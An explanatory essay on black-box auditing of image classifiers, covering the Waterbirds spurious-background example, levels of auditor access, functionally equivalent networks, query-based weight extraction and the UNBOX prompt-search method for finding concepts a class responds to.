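# Black-box auditing of image classifiers: searching for hidden features with generated concepts

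## What does an outside auditor see, and what is a hidden feature?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of birds or grades of an eye disease. Companies offer many classifiers as online services, where a customer sends an image and gets back a class, often with a confidence score. Black-box auditing tries to find out which features of an image such a classifier relies on, using only the images sent in and the answers that come back. In one branch of this work, the auditor uses language models to list properties of images that might matter and image generators to make pictures that have them. The auditor hopes to find features that the classifier depends on but nobody outside the company knows about, such as a pond that helps it recognise ducks.

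### From pixels to scores

A classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and returns one score per class. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of about 150,000 numbers. The scores are usually probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the label. The notation $f_k(x)$ means the score that the classifier returns for class $k$ on image $x$.

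Most current classifiers are neural networks. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function called an activation function (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the numbers (the activations) that the previous layer produced. To set the weights, the training algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels on many example images, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds this direction from the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to the weights.

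The layers between the pixels and the scores are the hidden layers, and the quantities they compute are the network's internal features. In trained image networks, researchers have found early neurons that detect edges and later ones that become active for wheels or grass. Nobody picks these features by hand. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, which can include features that are only correlated with the correct label. An internal feature can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of many. Freiesleben mentions one network in which researchers matched as many as 37 separate units to the concept "airplane".

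### A classifier that responds to water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study networks that classify pictures by their backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water scenes as oceans and lakes and the land scenes as bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of each class appears on its matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version in which the match is 100%. The dataset is still used, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

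Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on these pictures. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly when the test set had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, out of four, it classified 60.0% correctly.

In this example, "water in the background" is a concept, a property of images that people can name or recognise. It is also a spurious feature, because it often appears with the class "waterbird" in the training data but does not define it, so a mallard in a forest is still a waterbird. Water would be a spurious feature of these data even if no one had trained a network on them.

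Reliance is a statement about outputs. A classifier relies on a concept if its output changes systematically when the concept is present or absent. With $n$ cut-out birds $b_1, \dots, b_n$, each pasted onto both kinds of scene, a simple measure is the average difference in the waterbird score:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_{\text{waterbird}}(b_i \text{ on water}) - f_{\text{waterbird}}(b_i \text{ on land})\right]$$

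Suppose a mallard gets a score of 0.98 on a lake and 0.61 in a forest. If drops of that size recur across many birds, the classifier relies on the background. (Whether water counts for the class or trees count against it is a further question, since the swap changes both.)

An auditor who knows that the data contain a spurious feature still has to query the classifier to find out how much it relies on that feature. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same images in different ways. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% when they instead stopped ordinary training early. It rose to 84.6% when they combined the strong penalty with a training objective that minimises the error on the worst group. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all of these runs.

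The reliance is also distinct from the internal feature behind it. For Freiesleben, a part of a network must meet two conditions to represent a concept. It must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must alter the concept's role in the prediction. A network could contain a combination of neurons that tracks water closely but has almost no effect on the score. The network could also respond to lakes through something other than water, such as horizontal ripples or a patch of blue in the lower half of the picture.

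### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can examine depends on what the owner of the classifier hands over.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Count errors, and find birds whose label flips when the background changes |
| Scores | Measure changes too small to flip a label, and search for images that raise a score |
| Scores and training data | Count how often water goes with each class, and compare outputs with correct answers on the developer's own images |
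| Gradients | Calculate which change to each pixel would raise a score, and construct test images directly from that |
| Weights | Read every internal feature, remove or alter it, and retrain the network |

The mallard above shows the difference between the first two rows. Its label is "waterbird" both on the lake and in the forest, so an auditor using a label-only service would not see the 0.37 drop.

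The order is a convention, and papers divide the levels differently. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) describes access as a continuum and distinguishes seven levels, from an auditor who can only inspect the development process to one who knows everything the developer knows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) separates black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). It treats access to training data, code and documentation as a separate kind, called "outside-the-box" access. This seems right, since an auditor may have the data without the gradients, or the reverse. Policy work on large general-purpose models uses similar levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models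 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes black-, grey- and white-box levels for outside evaluators and ties them to the European Union's code of practice for such models.

Papers disagree about whether a model that reveals its output probabilities is a black box. Casper and colleagues count these probabilities as grey-box information. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers, calls a service a black box if it returns only class probabilities. The second usage fits commercial image services better. With black-box access in this sense, the auditor chooses the input images and sees only the outputs, with no access to weights, gradients, activations or training data. This definition covers the first two rows of the table.

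How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained about 3,000 small classifiers and gave simulated auditors varying amounts of access to them. In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for auditors with enough computing capacity to use them. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only labels had an AUROC of about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06.

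Goyal and colleagues explain the first result by noting that a gap between average outputs depends only on the outputs. The measure $R$ has the same form, so queries should be largely sufficient to establish reliance, provided the answers are honest. But these classifiers had only five numerical inputs each, and images can vary in so many ways that choosing what to query is a much bigger part of auditing an image classifier.

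An auditor with black-box access cannot observe any internal feature. If the waterbird classifier has a combination of neurons whose activation rises when an image shows more ripples, the developer can look it up, but the auditor can at best infer it from how the scores change. For the auditor, it is a hidden feature, meaning an internal feature that the auditor cannot observe and has not been told about. It is not hidden from the developer, even though it is in what engineers call a hidden layer.

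### Why auditors began to generate concepts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an influential earlier method for connecting networks with concepts. TCAV starts from the bottom row of the table. The standard example tests whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

The analyst first collects pictures of striped things (about 30 per concept were enough in one test) and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs all of them through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations there, $a(x)$ for image $x$. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

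The second half of the method uses gradients. Let $z$ be the network's raw zebra score as a function of the activations in that layer. For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates how $z$ would change if the activations moved a tiny step in the direction of stripes:

$$S(x) = \nabla z(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the vector is meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines, and the concept "female" for aprons, although neither network was trained to predict gender.

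For the waterbird classifier, the analyst would supply pictures of lakes, and TCAV could well show that water matters. An outside auditor could not run this test, because TCAV needs activations and gradients, which a black-box service does not give. TCAV also tests only concepts that someone supplies, so it cannot find one that nobody thought of. Kim and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work. Freiesleben adds that the method cannot test concepts that people do not have, because no one could collect the examples. Even a test of a familiar concept can mislead if the example pictures share some other property, as when the basketballs are the only orange things in the set.

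Later methods loosened the second requirement. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys several of them. One cuts images of a class into segments and groups similar segments. These groups are candidate concepts, but they have no names, so a person still has to look through them. Another matches neurons against the 20,000 most common English words using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space and so can measure how well they fit. Both methods still need activations and start from a stock of existing images.

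Image generators let an auditor make test images instead of collecting them. A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt, so "a mallard in a bamboo forest" yields an image that may not exist in any collection. A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, while the other learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. Small changes to the latent vector produce small changes in the picture, so an auditor can alter a bird or a face gradually. A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. It can describe what a group of pictures have in common, suggest what to try next, or check whether a generated picture contains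 what the prompt asked for.

Together these models make a concept search possible. It is a loop of four steps:

1. A language model proposes concepts that might raise the score of a class. For "waterbird" these could be webbed feet, reeds or a lake.
2. A generator draws images of each concept, preferably several, because any single picture also contains accidental details.
3. The auditor sends the images to the classifier and records the outputs.
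4. The outputs go back to the language model, which drops the concepts that did nothing and varies those that worked. After a high score for a duck on a lake, it might ask for the lake without the duck.

If the empty lake still gets a high waterbird score, the auditor has found something that a test set of bird photographs could not reveal, without using any images from the developer. The search can also find a concept that the auditor never had in mind, as long as the language model can describe it and the generator can draw it. The fourth step provides much less information if the service returns only labels. The auditor learns whether an image was labelled "waterbird", but cannot distinguish a concept that moved the score halfway to the threshold from one that did not move it at all.

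## What can outputs reveal about a network's internal features?

Suppose a concept search finds that an empty lake gets a high waterbird score and that most birds score higher on water than on land. The auditor could report that the classifier relies on water, and also that the network contains an internal feature for water, such as a neuron that activates when an image shows a lake. Queries can directly test whether the classifier relies on water, but not whether it contains that feature. An internal feature is part of the mechanism, the chain of hidden quantities that turns pixels into a score, and different mechanisms can produce the same scores.

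### Two networks that compute the same function

A simple example uses images with only two pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The background pixel $w$ is 1 for water and 0 for land. The bird pixel $b$ is 1 for a clear waterbird and 0 for no waterbird. Two networks classify these images, and each adds the outputs of its two hidden units to get the waterbird score. Both use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

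$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(w) + \text{ReLU}(b - w) \qquad\qquad f_B = \text{ReLU}(b) + \text{ReLU}(w - b)$$

If $w$ is larger than $b$, network A returns $w + 0$ and network B returns $b + (w - b)$, so both outputs equal $w$. If $b$ is larger, both networks return $b$. Each network therefore returns the larger of the two pixels for every possible image.

| Image | $w$ | $b$ | Units in A | Units in B | Score |
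|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Waterbird in a forest | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Clear waterbird, a little water | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |
| Clear waterbird, more water | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Networks A and B are functionally equivalent, so no query can distinguish them, and any measure of reliance on water gives the same value for both. But the first unit of A always equals the amount of water, while B has no such unit. In the last two rows, the change in water alters the hidden layer of A but not that of B, and the score stays at 0.9.

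The difference matters if the developer wants to remove the reliance on water. Deleting the unit $\text{ReLU}(w - b)$ from network B leaves $b$, a classifier that responds only to the bird. Deleting the water unit from network A leaves $\text{ReLU}(b - w)$, which gives a waterbird on a lake a score of 0. An auditor who has seen only outputs has no basis for recommending either deletion.

An empty lake scores 1 and an empty field scores 0. Identical activations in the hidden layer would give identical scores, so the layer must respond differently to the two images. This inference holds for any network in which all information passes through that layer. The scores don't show whether the difference is in one unit or spread over hundreds, or whether it corresponds to water itself.

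Every ReLU network also has the same outputs as some networks that differ from it only trivially, as *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the outputs if their connections move with them. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5. The resulting networks have the same features in a different order or at a different scale. No reordering or rescaling turns A into B.

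In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general theory of what experiments can establish about mechanisms. For any claim about a network, they calculate how much information each trial gives for telling the network apart from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If that amount is zero, more trials do not help. In one example, they compare a network of four units that feed back into one another with a chain in which signals only travel forward. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay sees the same probabilities in both, but their integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first network and 0 for the chain. Recording just one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer after about 17 trials.

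These pairs are constructed, but ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same task. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. (Perfect accuracy on a task is a weaker kind of agreement than functional equivalence, since the networks may still differ on other inputs.)

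### Classifiers that differ where nobody has looked

An auditor cannot query every image either. If each of the 150,000 or so numbers in an image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. A million queries would give the auditor the classifier's outputs for only a million of those images.

Suppose the auditor tests the two-pixel classifier at $0, 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ for both pixels, which takes 121 queries. Network C is network A with three more units:

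$$f_C = f_A - 10\left[\text{ReLU}(w - 0.52) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(w - 0.55) + \text{ReLU}(w - 0.58)\right]$$

The bracket is zero except when $w$ is between 0.52 and 0.58, so A and C agree on all 121 images. But on an image with $w = 0.55$ and $b = 0$, A returns 0.55 and C returns 0.25.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines a graded form of functional equivalence that covers this case. Two models are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of those inputs. If all values of $w$ are equally common, A and C are $(0, 0.06)$-functionally equivalent, and A and B are $(0, 0)$-functionally equivalent.

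C poses a less serious problem than B, because some queries would expose C. In this example, an auditor who picked values at random would soon find the dip. In real images, a region of disagreement can be far smaller, and a developer could put one there deliberately. More often, the auditor's images will lack some combination of features. Sagawa and colleagues trained waterbird networks in different ways. The networks had similar average accuracy and differed widely only on the worst combination of bird and background. An auditor with hardly any pictures of that combination would have rated the networks about the same.

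### The two-world bound

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often an auditor in this position must be wrong. The argument uses a safe world and a harmful world in which the auditor sees exactly the same evidence. For example, the service might be running network A in the safe world and network C in the harmful world, where the customers' photographs often have backgrounds around 0.55.

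The auditor approves the classifier, rejects it or abstains. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers makes no difference. The first answer is the same in both worlds, so the second query is too, and so on to the end. If the auditor makes some choices at random, the probabilities are still the same. Let $p$ be the probability of approving, $q$ the probability of rejecting and $r$ the probability of abstaining. Approving is the error in the harmful world and rejecting is the error in the safe world, so the error rates are $p$ and $q$. They add up to $1 - r$, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum:

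$$\max(p, q) \ge \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

An auditor who abstains 20% of the time has $r = 0.2$, so $p + q = 0.8$ and the error rate is at least 40% in one of the two worlds. It is exactly 40% in both if the auditor approves and rejects equally often. An auditor who approves 70% of the time and rejects 10% is wrong 70% of the time in the harmful world. Only abstaining more often lowers the bound, which reaches zero when the auditor always abstains.

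Behera and Payal apply the bound to updates of AI agents, such as a new rule about who may access certain records. They simulated 272 matched pairs of deployments, and each of the nine decision rules they tried made the same decisions for both members of every pair. This was inevitable because they built the pairs to look identical, and they don't estimate how common such pairs are in practice. The argument is standard in statistics and does not depend on agents or images. The bound applies only to the error in the worse of the two worlds. If harmful worlds are rare, an auditor who always approves, whatever the audit shows, will usually be right.

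The bound applies to networks A and C until a query falls into the dip, and to A and B permanently. A and B have the same outputs and therefore do the same harm, so the verdict for that pair is about whether the network has a unit for water. No query-based rule can do better on that question than the bound allows.

### Recovering the weights from queries

Outputs can sometimes reveal a network's interior. For some ReLU networks, an outsider can calculate the weights from queries alone.

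The method works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, and there the graph has a bend. In the two-pixel classifier, hold $b$ at 0.5 and raise $w$ from 0. The score stays at 0.5 until $w$ reaches 0.5 and then starts to rise. The bend reveals that some unit computes a multiple of $w - b$. Rolnick and Körding build a full reconstruction from such bends:

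1. They query the network along random lines through the input space and close in on each bend by repeatedly subdividing the line.
2. Around each bend they query short lines in other directions, which gives the local slope of the boundary where that unit switches.
3. They check which boundaries continue straight across the whole input space. These belong to the first hidden layer, and their slopes give its weights. Boundaries from deeper layers change direction where they cross those of earlier layers.
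4. From the size of each change of direction they calculate the weight between the two units involved, and so work through the network layer by layer.

They prove that this recovers the architecture and the weights of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions. The output must follow a different linear rule on each side of every boundary, and the boundaries of connected units must cross somewhere. In some networks that fail these conditions, the weights can change in other ways without changing the output. For instance, if one unit is always off whenever another is on, small changes to the weight between them have no effect. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

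The method cannot distinguish networks A and B. Within the permitted pixel values, the unit $\text{ReLU}(w)$ is active everywhere except at the very edge, so it produces no visible bend. The bend at $w = b$ is visible but does not show on which side its unit is active, so the unit could be either $\text{ReLU}(b - w)$ or $\text{ReLU}(w - b)$. If the service accepted pixel values outside the permitted range, a single query could distinguish the networks, because at $w = -1$ and $b = -0.5$, network A returns 0.5 and network B returns 0.

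Carlini and colleagues made the approach much more efficient by treating it as code-breaking. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the complete output, which is a single number that the network calculates with 64-bit precision. They also assume that all activation functions are ReLUs, the only assumption they regard as fundamental. Later work has dropped several of the others. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess the width of each layer in turn and look for signs that appear only when the guess is right or too high. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do something similar for small convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They recovered the architecture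 exactly, both from raw scores and from labels alone.

| Attack | Network | Architecture known | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer of 128 units, 100,480 parameters | Yes | 3.0 million |
| Shen and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 64 units, about 55,000 weights | No | 8.4 or 13.6 million, depending on the method |
| Liu and colleagues | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, raw scores | No | 1.5 million |

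The first two networks in the table classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and both attacks on the second took under three hours. Even at this size, the results have gaps. For three smaller networks, Shen and colleagues themselves supplied the units' correct signs in one version of the attack, so that errors in finding the signs would not affect the rest.

ResNet50, the network in the waterbird experiments, has about 25 million parameters in 50 layers. A commercial service may also round its scores, which hides small bends, and Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method. An auditor of such a service cannot currently count on recovering its weights. But attackers have needed fewer assumptions almost every year since 2020, so we cannot say that recovery from outputs is impossible for networks in general. It is impossible for twins such as A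 and B, because the permitted outputs do not contain the necessary information.

### Is there a single explanation to find?

An auditor who recovered the weights, or got them from the owner, could tell A from B at once. Even then, there might be more than one correct account of how a large network works.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when everything else was removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations. In larger versions of the experiment, the median number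 of explanations rose from 38 for layers of two units to 910,000 for layers of five, and no network had exactly one.

Results from language models support the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that two standard ways of disabling neurons (setting them to zero and replacing their activations with resampled ones) give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which different prompt templates for one task led to systematically different circuits.

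How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Their networks were tiny, and they found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once. Narrow claims are also easier to check than complete explanations. He and colleagues tested claims of the form "some set of at most $k$ components carries the answer" in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 by intervening on the components. Similarly, anyone with access to an image classifier's activations can check whether a particular unit changes when the water changes, and that question has one answer even though the question of how the network decides may have thousands.

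### What an output-only audit can claim

Suppose that, in 400 pairs of generated images, replacing a land background with water raises a classifier's waterbird score by 0.3 on average. An auditor with black-box access can conclude that the classifier relies on water backgrounds in images of this kind, and that something in its hidden layers must respond to the change. This evidence doesn't show that the network has a water detector or that it processes the background before the bird.

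Carnemolla and colleagues go further, writing that UNBOX, their search for text descriptions that raise a class's score, recovers "meaningful insight into a model's internal reasoning" without internal access. The classifier gives the search only the target class's score for each generated image. If run on networks A and B with the same random choices, the search would get the same scores at every step and return the same descriptions. Those descriptions therefore could not show whether a network had a unit for water, even if they mentioned water.

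The tests of UNBOX do not show which internal features a classifier uses. They check whether its descriptions are faithful by comparing them with class names and with captions of training images. A good match is evidence that a description fits the class, but a classifier could respond to that class through many different hidden units. The paper also reports that UNBOX performs about as well as methods that use weights and gradients. On tests like these, that means it describes classes about as well, which is useful to an auditor who has no access to the weights or gradients.

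If "internal reasoning" only loosely means what the classifier responds to, the disagreement is about wording. "Concepts that raise the class score" would then describe the result more accurately, and would not suggest that anyone had looked inside the network.

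## How does a search over text prompts find what a class responds to?

UNBOX searches for words that, when turned into pictures, get a high score for one class. It builds on activation maximisation, an older technique that generates an input to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Early versions adjusted the image itself and often produced uninterpretable patterns. UNBOX instead adjusts a sentence, and an image generator turns it into a picture. It therefore needs no gradients from the classifier, and it produces a list of words that an auditor can read.

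### One step of the search

Carnemolla and colleagues start each search from the prompt "a picture of a random object" and do not give the language models the name of the class. At step $t$, the generator $G$ (FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion model) turns the current prompt $p_t$ into a single image. The classifier returns its score for class $k$:

$$s_t = f_k(G(p_t))$$

UNBOX then turns this number into written advice. It first compares the score with a moving average of the earlier scores, and the difference is called the trend:

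$$\bar{s}_{t-1} = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}_{t-2} \qquad\qquad T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the latest score counts in the average. A trend above 0.0001 counts as "up", a trend below −0.0001 as "down" and anything in between as "flat". A second quantity, the intensity, measures how far the score is from a target of 0.01:

$$I_t = \max(0,\; 0.01 - s_t)$$

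The intensity of the change to the prompt is "strong", "moderate" or "micro", depending on the size of the score. A lookup table contains a short text for each combination of trend and intensity. For example, if the score is rising but still below 0.001, the text recommends strong variations in subject and context.

Two copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, rewrite the prompt. The first, the feedback agent, receives the prompt and the text from the table and suggests edits. If the score has not changed for three steps, it is instructed to try a different subject or setting. The second, the updater agent, applies the edits and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

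As an example with invented numbers, suppose the class is "snorkel", the prompt is "a turtle swimming near a coral reef", the average so far is 0.002 and the new image scores 0.006. The trend is $0.006 - 0.002 = 0.004$, which is far above the tolerance, so it counts as "up". The intensity is $0.01 - 0.006 = 0.004$. If that counts as "moderate", the table classifies the prompt as on the right track but needing more adjustment. The feedback agent might suggest adding a person, and the updater agent might write "a diver swimming with a turtle near a coral reef".

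With $\alpha = 0.3$, the average then rises to $0.3 \times 0.006 + 0.7 \times 0.002 = 0.0032$. If the picture with the diver scores 0.003, the trend is −0.0002 and the advice changes to "down". But UNBOX draws only one picture per prompt, and the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The drop from 0.006 to 0.003 could be due to the diver or to a turtle that happened to face the other way. A tolerance of 0.0001 doesn't filter out chance differences this large. Drawing several pictures per prompt would, but it would take several times as much compute to generate them.

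### How the search arrives at single words

UNBOX gives its feedback agent two kinds of memory. The local memory contains the last ten prompts with the feedback on each, so that the search does not return to something it has just rejected. The global memory contains every prompt that has scored at least 0.01. UNBOX splits these prompts into words, drops words such as "a" and "near", and draws a new picture from each remaining word alone. It keeps the five words with the highest scores. When the search ends, it uses these five words, ranked by score, as the description of the class.

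In the snorkel example, "diver", "turtle" and "reef" would each get a picture. This helps because the list can collect several things that raise the score even if the current prompt mentions only one. For the class "dog sled", Carnemolla and colleagues name huskies, snow, sleds and people in winter clothing as possible triggers.

A word can make the list even if its effect is small. The usual version of ImageNet, the photo collection on which most standard classifiers train, has 1,000 classes. A classifier that spread its probability evenly would give each class 0.001, and the threshold for the global memory is only ten times that. A single word also doesn't isolate a concept. A picture of "reef" usually contains water and fish as well, and any of these could have raised the snorkel score.

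The search ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target class. This second rule limits what UNBOX can discover. Once the search for "golf ball" reaches a prompt about golf balls, it may get ten hits in a row and stop. If the classifier also responds to smooth green lawns, the search may end before it finds them.

### Comparison with methods that have more access

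Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes and two networks, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They ran each search three times and compared the results with those of three other methods. CLIP-Dissect and WWW use a network's weights and a set of images to attach words to individual neurons. DEXTER, which Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues introduced in *DEXTER* (2025), searches for prompts using gradients and needs the weights but no images.

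The first part of the comparison matches the five words for each class with the class name. The second matches them with frequent keywords from machine-written captions of 100 training images per class. The third uses the five words as text queries on ImageNet's validation images. Each cell gives the result for ResNet50, then for ViT.

| Method | Access | Class names | Training captions | Validation images |
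|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Scores | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The paper calls the numbers in the first two parts similarities, but they are probably the share of classes that the words matched correctly. Random words score 0.03, about 1 in 30, and the paper elsewhere calls the 0.64 an accuracy. If so, UNBOX's words matched about 19 of 30 classes correctly on ResNet50 and 15 on ViT.

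This is a good result for a method that uses only scores. UNBOX comes first on ViT in two of the three parts. It does worse than CLIP-Dissect in all three on ResNet50, and worse than WWW on the validation images for both networks. Its lead over WWW on class names for ResNet50 (0.64 against 0.60) is smaller than the standard deviation across its own three runs (0.09). CLIP-Dissect and WWW also weren't designed for this task. Carnemolla and colleagues combined the labels of four neurons in the second-to-last layer with the label of the output neuron to get five words per class.

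### What a match with the class name measures

An auditor usually knows the class names already, since a commercial service returns them with every answer. Recovering the name "snorkel" from scores alone shows that the search reaches images the classifier recognises, but the auditor wants to find what else the class responds to, such as water.

The two aims can conflict. For half of the 30 classes, annotators had marked all five of a network's most active features as spurious. If a classifier recognises snorkels mainly by water, a faithful description is "water, waves, fish", which may match the name "snorkel" poorly. Carnemolla and colleagues make this point and suggest that some low scores reflect real bias in the classifier. They may be right, but if a low score can count as a discovery, the test can hardly go against the method. Separate results for the two halves would be more informative,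 because a search that finds spurious features should match the names well for the 15 classes with core features (those that belong to the object) and worse for the other 15. Carnemolla and colleagues report only the average over all 30.

Its best evidence of unexpected features comes from examples. On ResNet50, water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" without any snorkel in the picture, and general outdoor sports scenes triggered "baseball player". On ViT, "space bar" responded to people typing whether or not the key was visible, and "library" responded to classrooms and notice boards. An outside auditor could check findings like these by, for example, generating a dozen images of empty sea and reading their "snorkel" scores.

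Some other examples depend on heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that most influence a score. For "horizontal bar", the heatmap often highlights the straight edge of an unrelated object. Grad-CAM needs gradients and activations, so an auditor with black-box access would have the generated picture and the list of words but not the heatmap that explains them.

Two of the examples also disagree with the annotations. UNBOX's results suggest that ResNet50 recognises daisies by the vegetation behind them and that ViT recognises libraries by their general setting. The class list in *DEXTER* puts both "daisy" and "library" among the classes whose five main features were all core. UNBOX may have found something that the annotators missed, or these networks may differ from the one they examined. The generator could also be responsible, if it tends to draw daisies in a meadow.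 Nothing in the paper decides between these explanations. (It also lists human validation among its contributions but describes no study with human participants.)

### Waterbirds, blonde hair and the training data

Two further experiments test more directly whether UNBOX finds spurious features. One uses Waterbirds, and the other uses CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, with a classifier that predicts whether a person is blonde. Few blonde people in CelebA are men, so a classifier can learn to associate blonde hair with women.

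Carnemolla and colleagues start these experiments from a more specific prompt, such as "a picture of a bird", and raise both score thresholds from 0.01 to 0.9. Whenever a picture gets a high score, LLaVA, a multimodal language model, lists five details in it. The most frequent details become the description of the class. These included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

The next step is to see whether the words help to repair the classifier:

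1. CLIP compares the words with every training image and picks out the images whose details fit the opposite class, such as a waterbird among branches.
2. These images form separate groups.
3. The researchers train a new classifier with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group objective.

On Waterbirds, the new classifier correctly labelled 88.6% of images in its worst group, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same objective with the true groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.0%, as high as with the true groups. DEXTER's words led to slightly higher accuracy, with 90.5% on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA.

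The paper's comparison lists UNBOX as using neither weights nor data, which is true only of the search. Steps 1 and 3 need the developer's training images and the ability to train a network on them. An outside auditor could report the word "water" to the developer but could not produce the 88.6% figure.

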